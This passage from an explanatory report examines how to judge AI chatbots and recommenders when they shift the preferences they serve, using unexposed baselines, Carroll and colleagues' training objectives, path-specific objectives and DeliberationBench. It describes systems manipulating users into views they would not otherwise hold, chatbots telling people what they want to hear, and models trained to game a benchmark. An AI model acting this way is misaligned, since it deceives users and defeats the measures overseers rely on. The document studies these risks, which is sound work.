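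The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the country where it is asked. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so a pollster who asked only one of these questions could report a large majority on either side. In the five American surveys that Roser compares, the positive share ranges from 9%, where people could choose a middle answer, to 34% in a Quinnipiac University poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

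The polls could also miss a fairly large influence. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Suppose the share of these daily users who think AI is moving too fast is ten percentage points lower because of chatbots, and nobody else has been affected. Without chatbots, the national figure would have been 66.5% instead of 64%. That 2.5-point difference is smaller than the poll's 2.9-point margin of error.

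## Judging by what people would have wanted without the system

The calculation that chatbots could have moved a national poll from 66.5% to 64% started from an assumed figure for opinion without chatbots. If the council had a real figure for its own city, it could compare the new bus network with that instead of with today's poll. This figure is the *unexposed baseline*, meaning the preferences people would have had without the AI system's influence. The council has to estimate it, because the same residents cannot both use the chatbot for a year and go without it.

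### Three estimates of the baseline

Take the invented city again, where the system favours 70 on the scale from a stop near every home (0) to the fastest average journey (100), and today's poll puts the average resident at 50. The council has three ways to estimate where residents would have been:

- **An earlier poll.** Before the chatbot arrived, the average was 40. By that standard the system is 30 points away from what residents want, and not 20 as today's poll suggests.
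- **A group kept off the system.** At the launch, the council picks some residents at random and gives them a plain timetable page instead of the chatbot. A year later their average is 45, because a large employer has moved to the edge of the city and more people have a long commute. The mismatch is then 25 points, and the chatbot accounts for only half of the change since the earlier poll.
- **A modelled path.** If nobody stayed off the chatbot, an analyst can use past data to predict how opinion would have drifted. The answer depends on the model, and a projection of 43 would put the mismatch at 27.

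Twitter, now X, used the second method after it began ranking posts by machine learning in 2016. It kept a random group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed without personalization. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this experiment in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to measure how much the ranking amplified different politicians. In six of the seven countries they studied, it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They compared what the feeds showed people. To find out whether the ranking also changed what people wanted, Twitter would have had to poll both groups.

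### Training objectives that use the baseline

A developer could also build the baseline into training, so that the system is no longer rewarded for changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define three such objectives in their model, where $\theta$ is a person's state of mind and $R_\theta$ is how the person rates an action in that state. All three refer to $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the policy of doing nothing.

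*Natural-shifts reward* uses the ratings people would have given if the system had left them alone:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

The probability is that of the person being in state of mind $\theta$ at step $t$ if the system had done nothing. Conspiracy videos would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Without the system he would have stayed as he was, so his totals are the same as under initial reward, and the system does not influence him. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he would have recovered after one step without the system, so only natural Bob's ratings count from the second step on, which avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause.

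The objective can still push people into lives they come to hate. Derek wants to be a poet even though it would make him miserable, and he would have kept that ambition if the system had done nothing. The policy that scores best therefore pushes him into poetry.

*Constrained real-time reward* goes back to people's current ratings but forbids any influence on them. If $v_t$ is the person's rating of step $t$ in their state of mind at that step, the objective is

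$$\text{maximize} \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{H-1}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the whole path of a person's states of mind, and every possible path must be exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Useful influence breaks this rule as much as harmful influence does. Since $\theta$ includes beliefs, the city's chatbot could hardly tell Maria anything she did not already know. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

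Their third proposal, *ParetoUD*, allows influence on one condition. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total expected rating of policy $\pi$ by someone in state of mind $\theta$. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\Theta$ contains every state of mind that some policy could bring about. From the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy does better by some ratings and at least as well by all the others. Carroll and colleagues describe the condition as a broader version of a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who asks whether people judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

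In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A Taylor who became a cook would prefer cooking, and a Taylor who became a teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them, and Taylor today, think staying undecided is the worst outcome. An assistant that encourages either career therefore passes the test.

Bob's case has no such agreement. Suppose the system shows him videos on $k$ of ten steps. His two sets of ratings give

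$$EU_{\text{natural}} = 100 - 110k, \qquad EU_{\text{converted}} = -1{,}000 + 200k.$$

Natural Bob's total is 100 under inaction. Even one video would make him worse off, so any policy that shows a video fails. Converted Bob would gain 200 from every video, but the rule compares each Bob only with himself, so converted Bob's gain cannot make up for natural Bob's loss, and inaction is the only policy left. Diana's numbers are identical, so the rule also prevents her personal trainer from nudging her to exercise.

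Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction often in real settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. This is a reasonable answer for a feed of conspiracy videos, but it helps a council less, because a city has to run some bus network and any change to it will leave somebody worse off.

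The rule also means that preferences nobody holds can block a plan. If a chatbot could turn some residents against all public transport, the ratings they would then give count against every plan for more buses, even if the chatbot never changes their minds.

### Penalties for influence

A developer can also make influence costly without forbidding it. In their simulation of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized version to maximize a sum of three scores:

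$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}) \,\right].$$

Each $r_t(u)$ is the value of the item the user chose, judged by preferences $u$. The three sets of preferences are the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the size of the penalty. An item that the user would enjoy only after their preferences changed scores well by their current preferences and badly by the other two sets.

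The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, the researchers would have used the preferences of users who could see everything available and choose freely, but no such users exist.

With equal weights, the penalized recommender's total was 16.05, compared with 6.33 for the version that maximized only long-term engagement. The researchers had trained the penalized recommender on this same total, so the result mainly shows that training can reduce such shifts, with some loss of engagement.

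Their other test is closer to a company's situation, because a company does not know how its users' preferences develop. The researchers trained a model to predict this from records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had chosen, then trained new recommenders on its predictions. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, these scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model's estimates put the two in the right order, but its estimate for the second was 7.17, more than double the true score. A model like this may be good enough to choose between two feeds and still give a poor estimate of how much they influence users. The error would be much harder to notice with real users, because nobody can look up their true preferences.

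### Scoring as if opinions had not moved

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive altogether. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give political beliefs as a possible example. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effects on the reward, excluding any that pass through the delicate part.

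In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes them in and earns 10. With a path-specific objective, the robot scores each plan as if the person were still on the short way. Pushing them in gains nothing because the short way still counts as blocked, so the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short way.

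Write $Z$ for the delicate part and $\bar a$ for a default action. The score of an action $a$ is then

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the return from $a$ if the delicate part had developed as it would have after $\bar a$. For the city's chatbot, this means the approval an answer would earn from residents whose opinions had developed as if the chatbot had given some default answer. If an answer wins approval only by changing opinions, the change adds nothing to its score.

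Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in $Z_{\bar a}$, which match the council's three estimates fairly closely. A developer can freeze opinions at their starting point, apply a rule for how they usually drift, or simulate how they would develop under a trusted default system. When the researchers tried these on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, all three slowed the change in users' interests by a similar amount without meaningfully reducing accuracy, though simulating a default did slightly better.

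None of them stopped the change, because on that site even random recommendations shift users' interests. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only where unintended influence does little harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people are influenced from many directions and can think critically. The autocomplete experiments give reason to doubt this, since the suggestions shifted people's opinions even though nothing rewarded the assistant for shifting them. An assistant trained on a path-specific objective could bias the council's poll in the same way.

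Experiments generally cannot measure the path-specific effect beyond a single step either. Suppose the chatbot's answer leads Maria to try the new bus. The ride affects both how useful she finds the chatbot and her opinion of the network, but only the first effect belongs in the score. To compute the score, the developer needs to know how useful Maria would find the chatbot if she had taken the ride but held the opinions she would have had without it. A simulation can combine these two conditions, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well it models Maria.

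### Whether anyone can measure the baseline

If the council has no poll from before the launch, it might switch the chatbot off for a month and poll again, but the new poll could still reflect the chatbot's influence. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* with the language app Duolingo. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would still speak the language almost as well as before, but it would be absurd to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Opinions seem to have lasted in the same way on X, where switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on.

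The council could instead compare users with residents who have never used the chatbot, but once most people use a system, those who don't are unusual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is now essentially impossible to find non-users of social media who represent the general population.

Paying some users to stop creates a similar problem. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured how much AI tools speed up programmers' work (METR, 2026). A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thinks their absence made the speed-up look smaller than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Residents who agree to give up the chatbot probably also relied on it least, and it may have influenced them least.

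Even a random group that has never used the chatbot will talk to people who do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Compared with a control group, the message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals who did and did not see the message would have missed most of the effect.

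Suppose the city's chatbot moves its users from 40 to 50, and their conversations move everyone else from 40 to 44. The council will find a gap of six points and take 44 as the baseline, although the true baseline is 40 and the effect on users is ten points.

Influence can also spread through the system itself. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform that trains its recommender on feedback from all its users together. If an experiment changes what some users watch, the recommender learns from this and changes what it shows the control group too. A chatbot that learns from everybody's ratings could make a comparison between two versions less reliable in the same way.

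Most of these errors make the chatbot's influence look too small. A large gap between users and the unexposed group is therefore good evidence of influence, but a small gap is weak evidence that there was none. Given the six-point gap, the council could say the true mismatch is probably at least 26 points, not the 20 in today's poll. Spillover can occasionally make the gap overstate the chatbot's effect on its users, for example if enthusiastic users annoyed their neighbours into opposing the new buses.

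The council can reduce spillover by comparing whole towns, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend using larger units like these. Suppose forty towns plan to adopt the chatbot. They could draw lots for which twenty get it first, and poll residents of all forty before the launch and again a year later. People talk mostly to others in their own town, so the measured effect would include much of the spillover. With only forty towns, the estimate would be less precise than one from thousands of individuals, and national news would still reach all of them. The comparison also has to start before everyone has the chatbot, so it is too late for a system that already reaches the whole country.

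### Without which system?

Without the city's chatbot, a resident would still have encountered AI. She might have used a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its links, read a local report that a journalist drafted with an assistant, or asked a colleague who had asked another chatbot. To determine what its chatbot changed, the council therefore first has to specify what residents would have used instead.

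According to Carroll and colleagues, studies of whether social media algorithms amplify some content have compared them with a chronological feed, another recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. Each comparison can produce a different estimate of the algorithm's influence. In their own invented example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues defined "doing nothing" as showing the news that a site ranked by users' votes would show, and they admit that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

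Testing systems one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose residents can choose between three chatbots that all mention journey times but leave out the lost stops, and together the chatbots have moved opinion by ten points. If the council removes one, its users will ask another and get the same answer, so opinion won't change. By this test, none of the three has any influence. The test works for narrow questions, such as whether the city's chatbot moves opinion more than a plain timetable page would, but not for AI as a whole, because there is no town without AI left to compare.

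An earlier poll avoids this difficulty if it is old enough, but it leaves out everything people have learned since. Some residents who preferred the old network have now tried both, and others have moved away. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that keeps serving his original preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Most residents of the bus city also had no view on bus routes before the change, so the earlier poll's average of 40 describes only those who did.

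The council cannot get an unexposed opinion on its other question, whether the chatbot serves residents well. People who have never used the chatbot can say what they expect of it, but not how well it has served them. The baseline is therefore much more useful for judging the buses, or public attitudes to AI in general, than for judging users' satisfaction with a particular assistant.

### The authority of untouched preferences

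Even a perfect estimate of what residents would have wanted without the chatbot might not deserve much weight. Residents who never used it got their views on buses from the local paper, their parents, their schools and decades of car advertising. It is not obvious why the council should prefer views shaped by these influences to views that a chatbot also helped to shape.

Removing only one influence can leave measured support more distorted than before. Suppose the chatbot raises support for the new network by six points and taxi firms lower it by five. Today's poll is then one point above what support would be without either. The baseline without the chatbot is five points below that level, because the taxi firms' effect remains.

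Economists had a similar argument about advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him these goods would be admirable. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to have fewer demons than to buy more goods.

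In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), Friedrich Hayek agreed that people would not want most of what civilization offers if they had to think of it themselves, but denied that this makes such wants unimportant. Nobody would miss night buses if no city had ever run one, but a nurse who finishes work at two in the morning may need one badly. Hayek's point is a strong reason not to treat what people would have wanted without the system as what they really want.

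This objection is much weaker against using the baseline to check a system's claims about itself. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* notes that Galbraith saw a good case for satisfying even wants with frivolous or immoral origins, but objected to defending production on the ground that it satisfies wants it has itself created. The council can accept that residents' new preference for speed is real and important, and still refuse to count it as evidence that the planning software understood them.

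On this view, the baseline detects influence and does not have to define what is right. Carroll and colleagues use it this way. They say they do not know which changes in preferences are good, and propose investigating further when preferences depart far from the baseline. Their penalized recommender goes further, because it discourages every departure before anyone has investigated it.

If the towns' experiment found a ten-point gap, the council could start by asking people in both groups how long the average journey takes and which estates lose a stop. If chatbot users knew more about both, the gap might come largely from what they had learned, and the unexposed group would be the worse guide to what residents want. If they knew the journey times but had never heard about the stops, the council could tell a random half of them about the stops and see how far their opinions moved back.

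## Judging by what people would want after reflection or deliberation

If the council tells a random half of residents about the lost stops and polls them again, it learns how far the chatbot's omission moved opinion. It also gets a second set of preferences by which it could judge the bus network. An *idealised preference* is what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information or careful reflection. Historical tests of autonomy look at how a preference arose, but when idealised preferences are the standard, any preference that survives the better conditions counts, wherever it came from. This standard therefore avoids Hayek's objection, because the nurse who finishes work at two in the morning would want a night bus however much she learned.

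### Informed and laundered preferences

An *informed preference* is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts, with nothing else about them changed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Similarly, Maria may support the new network only because she assumes it keeps her stop.

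Fred's case is easy because he has one goal and lacks one fact. Residents lack many facts about the buses, and someone has to choose which ones to tell them. Suppose 70% approve of the new network at first, 55% approve once they hear about the lost stops, and 63% approve once they also hear that keeping the stops would raise fares. The last two figures both describe informed preferences, so the council can pick the result by deciding when to stop adding facts. If the council asks an AI model to list the relevant facts, it hands that decision to the system it is judging, or to one much like it.

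More information may also leave an ugly preference unchanged. A resident might like the new network because it keeps people from the estates out of the centre. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from this kind of case. A theory that counts only satisfaction cannot distinguish between a starving person's benefit from food and a sadist's pleasure in cruelty. The usual remedy is to protect people with rights, but Goodin thinks we should first see whether the "dirty" preferences can be laundered, since there is more to a person's preferences than a ranking of outcomes.

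It matters a great deal who does the laundering. Critics of filtering say that power-seekers would misuse it, and Elster reads Goodin as replying that people can censor themselves. If residents censor themselves, the council no longer does the filtering, but the chatbot can still influence it. A resident who has learned from the chatbot that asking for a nearby stop is selfish, because it slows everyone else down, may suppress a fair complaint.

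### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to correct for much more than missing facts. He proposed that an AI able to reshape the world should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. He named three things that should make it cautious:

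- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the present person. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other improved wishes.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the improved wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.

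Under the rules he sketched, some of which he revised before finishing the essay, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, whereas a poll counts everyone equally. He did not think people should apply these rules to one another. He wrote that if a politician claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, we should not believe the politician.

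The circularity returns because somebody has to define "improved" before an AI can work out what improved people want. Yudkowsky accepted this and proposed that programmers write the first definition, which the AI would use to find out what definition humanity would prefer. He admitted that different first definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. Perdomo and colleagues' stable models have the same weakness, since each is the best fit to data it helped produce.

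The AI would also change the people whose wishes it was extrapolating, because its own actions would be among the strongest influences on their future. Yudkowsky saw that the reasoning might then loop forever, and he had not solved the problem. In a mailing-list post, he added that the collective volition would also decide the AI's own code, so it is not an external target that an independent AI tries to satisfy. That may be a sensible way to build such a system, but it leaves no separate standard to judge the system by.

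He considered adding an outside check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But an American of 1800 who looked at the year 2000 might have rejected it out of disgust at interracial marriage. A judge from before a change in values may reject real moral progress, and one from after it may approve only because their own values have changed.

A council could face these problems on a small scale if a company offered to predict what residents would want with full information. A model that scores networks by average journey time may well predict that informed residents would use the same measure. The council could explain the prediction to Maria and ask whether she agrees, which is Yudkowsky's test of a short distance. But if the same model writes the explanation, her agreement may only show that the explanation was persuasive, so she would need to hear objections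 from another source.

### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll* puts real people in something like these better conditions. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and according to Cosmos Institute, organizers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries.

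Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench on the idea that a chatbot should influence people in roughly the way a deliberative poll would. This standard is attractive because people only have to agree on what counts as a fair process, not on which way opinion should move. The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Its twelve topics cover rules for chatbots and national political issues such as taxes, voting and fossil fuels.

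The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. Three quarters of them discussed that topic with one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The rest, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. Nobody told the models to argue for a side. The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and afterwards everyone rated the proposals again.

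After people discussed the topic, their ratings differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on national politics and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. Like the budget changes in Google DeepMind's experiment, these averages count changes in either direction and include some random variation. The 0.94 figure therefore can't be compared with the 9.4 points out of 100 that chatbots achieved when researchers told them to persuade, even though the two would match on a scale of the same length. Hewitt and colleagues describe the influence they found as modest by comparison.

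For the main test, they compared the average change on each proposal, this time keeping its direction, with the change in the earlier poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. An association this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance, both for national politics ($p = 0.02$) and for rules for chatbots ($p = 0.01$).

The control group showed no evidence of an association ($p = 0.46$ and $p = 0.26$), which suggests that the match came from discussing the topic and not just from using a chatbot or answering twice. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the main group, so the study could have missed a weak association there.

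The polls reduced disagreement, but the chatbot conversations did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31. After the conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 and the partisan gap did not detectably change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that chatbots may be more likely than an opponent in a discussion group to tell people what they want to hear.

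Part of the contrast may not come from the chatbots. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large international deliberative polls, one of which supplied the chatbot questions for DeliberationBench. People who answered the survey twice, without deliberating, consistently moved closer together, while those who deliberated moved closer on some issues and further apart on others. The rise in disagreement after the chatbot conversations was also not clearly different from the change in the travel group ($p = 0.07$).

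### What a matching direction proves

A correlation between two sets of changes can be perfect even when they disagree. If $x$ is the change in the poll and $y$ the change after talking to a chatbot, the correlation is 1 whenever

$$y = a + bx \quad \text{with } b > 0,$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Suppose a chatbot reproduces the effect of deliberation exactly and also adds half a point of support to every proposal its maker would like.

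| Invented proposal | Change in the deliberative poll | Change after the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, with notice | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Offer humanlike characters | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Track users' online activity | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Use past conversations, without notice | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The correlation is 1, even though the chatbot has turned two losses of support into gains. Someone would have to check each proposal separately to notice this. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences in this way, especially those that benefit the company that made the model.

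A chatbot can also move people in the same direction as a poll by worse means, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided account. In their post for Cosmos Institute, the researchers therefore recommend using DeliberationBench together with tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign, but do not claim that a correlation of 1 would be ideal. A positive correlation mainly rules out the worst cases.

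They also warn developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. A model trained this way would learn to reproduce the conclusions of a few hundred people by whatever means worked, which would remove the reason for trusting those conclusions. It would also lose points for giving users a good argument that the poll's participants never heard. Nobody knows how much a poll's result depends on who happened to take part.

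Hewitt and colleagues find it encouraging that the six models influenced people in very similar ways, but Lindblom's argument about competition makes this similarity less encouraging. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated OpenAI's GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, even though the two had similar effects on opinion. The council would learn very little from ratings like these about how a chatbot influences residents.

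### A standard that a developer helped to set

The chatbot questions come from a forum that Meta held in October 2023 with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Meta also makes one of the six models in the experiment, so the researchers measured its model against a poll that Meta had helped to organize.

According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The agenda included whether chatbots should seem human or discuss offensive topics. All twelve main questions concerned how chatbots should behave or how people may use them. None was about whether companies like Meta should own them, which Lindblom would have called a grand issue.

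Participants became more favourable to AI. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists results from ten national samples at Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. Positive views of AI rose in every sample, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey.

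We would expect that pattern if the forums promoted AI, but also if people learned that their suspicions were unfounded. Other results are evidence that the forums did not simply promote AI. In the 2023 forum, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. At a 2025 forum on AI glasses, which Meta sells, opposition to glasses that determine automatically when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, mostly because people who had been neutral or unsure came to oppose them. However, Meta still influenced which questions people answered.

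### Elster's objections to public discussion

Elster preferred a politics that changes people's preferences through discussion over one that only adds them up. The hope is that people who have to argue in public cannot defend a proposal by saying "because it is good for me", and that after talking about the common good for long enough they come to care about it. Elster raised seven objections to this hope to strengthen the theory.

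Two of these problems are that people may have deep and reasonable differences about what is good, and that there is never time to talk until everyone agrees. Deliberative polls handle both easily because they end with a private survey, which records the remaining differences instead of requiring agreement.

Deliberative polls do less to address Elster's worry about who takes part. He thought that a duty to join political discussions would be paternalistic, and that demanding a lot of time would favour privileged people and those who want power. Deliberative polls pay volunteers instead, but the volunteers still select themselves. For the 2023 forum, the survey company YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans. About a third were interested, and of the 968 invited, 393 took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education and consider them representative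 of the country, but this weighting can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

Two more of Elster's objections concern self-interest. If discussion persuades only some people to put the common good first, the others can take advantage of them, and the result may be worse than with no discussion. People are also good at finding theories on which whatever benefits them benefits everyone. A resident of the centre may sincerely believe that faster buses are the only way to save the local economy. A poll's experts can challenge the theory, but they can't stop people from favouring it out of self-interest.

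The last two are group-think and conformity. Errors people make on their own may partly cancel out, but a group can lead all its members into the same mistake. People may also sincerely change their minds just because they see which way the majority is going, and a secret ballot doesn't prevent that. Elster said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it.

Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence on conformity. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of participants before and after the event. Ignoring ties,

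$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs still in the same order} - \text{pairs now in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If everyone moves halfway towards the average, they stay in the same order and $\tau$ stays at 1. Compared with answering the survey twice without deliberating, deliberation lowered $\tau$ on 97% of the questions in one forum and 93% in the other, so people did not all just move towards the average.

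But they may still have conformed to their own small groups. Someone who starts at 4 in a supportive group may end at 6, while someone who starts at 5 in a sceptical group ends at 3. Their order has reversed, although each has only followed their group.

In a third event, at 38 American colleges, the researchers compared what people said with how opinions changed. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. Members of those groups who had not spoken on the subject did too, though to a slightly lesser extent. The link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications for their views, which would be surprising if people were only following the majority. It was not comparably stronger in groups that brought up new information. The study is observational, so a group's arguments may reflect opinions that were already changing.

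### Whether briefings and moderators steer the result

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the briefing. The Meta forums' control groups received no materials, heard no experts and joined no discussions, so comparing them with the participants measures only the effect of the whole event. If the briefing leaned towards one side, its effect would look like the effect of deliberation. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose the material cannot do so from a neutral standpoint.

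The council could test this. Two committees, one nominated by supporters of the new network and one by its opponents, could each write a briefing they consider fair, and the council could assign the briefings to groups at random. If groups with different briefings ended up with similar opinions, the choice of briefing would matter little. If they ended up ten points apart, the council would have to report both results and could not call either one the residents' considered view.

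Software moderated the discussions at these forums. It limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet people to speak, stepped in if someone was rude and moved the group through the agenda. Its advantage over a human moderator is that it has no personal opinion about buses or chatbots. But a hundred human moderators would have different habits, whose effects might partly cancel, while one program treats every group the same way. If short turns favour simple arguments, for example, they do so in every group. Elster's point about coordinated errors therefore also applies to the rules of the discussion.

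AI has also begun to supply information to deliberative polls. Before the 2025 forum, 56.5% of participants used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. That restriction should limit what the chatbot can add, but it still selects which parts of the briefing to mention and how to summarize them.

Even a fair process does not explain why its result should bind people who were not there. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens for "blind deference" to the judgement of others. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) replies that people can reasonably take account of others' views in many ways without deferring blindly. The council could publish the arguments that changed participants' minds and let other residents judge them. It would be harder to justify announcing that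 residents "really" oppose the new network because three hundred of them opposed it after a weekend of discussion.

### Renewing the polls when everyone already uses AI

DeliberationBench needs new polls because old ones go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. The three polls on national politics took place between 2019 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants in new polls may hold opinions that chatbots helped to form.

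This affects the benchmark even if deliberation works perfectly. Suppose well-run deliberation always brings residents to 55 on the 0-to-100 bus scale, wherever they start. An old poll that began at 40 would show a rise of 15 points. If a chatbot has since moved residents to 60, a new poll would show a fall of 5. A chatbot that keeps pushing people upwards would then score well against the old poll, even though it has already pushed them past 55. A renewed benchmark should therefore record where participants end up as well as which way they move.

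It is unclear whether deliberation leads people to the same views. At the 2023 forum, the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, which suggests that it might. But the two groups took part in the same discussions, so they may have moved toward each other's views without correcting anything the users had learned from a chatbot.

Americans at Meta's forums also reached different views in different years. After deliberating, 54.4% saw AI as having a positive impact in 2023, compared with 47.2% in 2025. The two forums covered different topics, and AI had changed in between, so people may have had good reasons to reach a different view. Still, the difference shows that one year's considered judgement can't simply be used in place of another's.

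The forty towns from the previous section would allow a better test. The council could hold separate deliberative polls in towns with and without the chatbot, using the same briefing. Suppose that before deliberation, average opinion is 50 in the towns with the chatbot and 44 in the others. If the averages afterward are 47 and 46, deliberation has removed most of the difference. If they are 52 and 46, the chatbot's influence remains in full, because the gap is still six points. This test is no longer possible once every town has the chatbot.

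Running enough polls is a separate problem. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) asks whether automated deliberation could spread some of the benefits to the wider public. If it could, the software that moderates the discussions would also influence the democratic will, and somebody would have to check it too. To test each new model cheaply, Hewitt and colleagues plan to replace most of the people who talk to chatbots with simulated users, and to bring in real people when the simulation finds something unusual. The polls would still involve real citizens, but a simulation that shares the chatbot's blind spots may miss unusual results.

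Replacing the citizens with simulations as well would come close to asking an AI to extrapolate the public's volition. Models reasoning together have done well on problems with checkable answers, but *Can LLMs deliberate?* argues that existing tests cannot assess their reasoning on contested questions of value. Even if simulated residents reasoned well, they might not know what the buses are like. A random sample of real residents will probably include a few people from the estates that are losing a stop, who can tell the others about it even if the briefing and the chatbot both left it out.

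## Standards that do not rest on current preferences

If the council uses a deliberative poll, it still judges a system by what people want, even though they have had a weekend of good information. The council could instead use a standard that doesn't depend on approval. It might ask how the chatbot influences people, how it lets their preferences develop over time, what the buses enable residents to do, or whether residents can still get rid of either system.

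### Open, truthful and resistible influence

A conversation can change Maria's mind fairly or unfairly, whatever she ends up wanting. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish three kinds of influence. *Persuasion* gives people reasons or incentives that they can weigh and turn down, such as overtime pay for working late. *Coercion* leaves them only one acceptable option, for example by threatening to fire them if they don't stay. *Manipulation* is hidden influence on how they decide, so a manipulated worker, unlike a coerced one, may not know why she stayed late.

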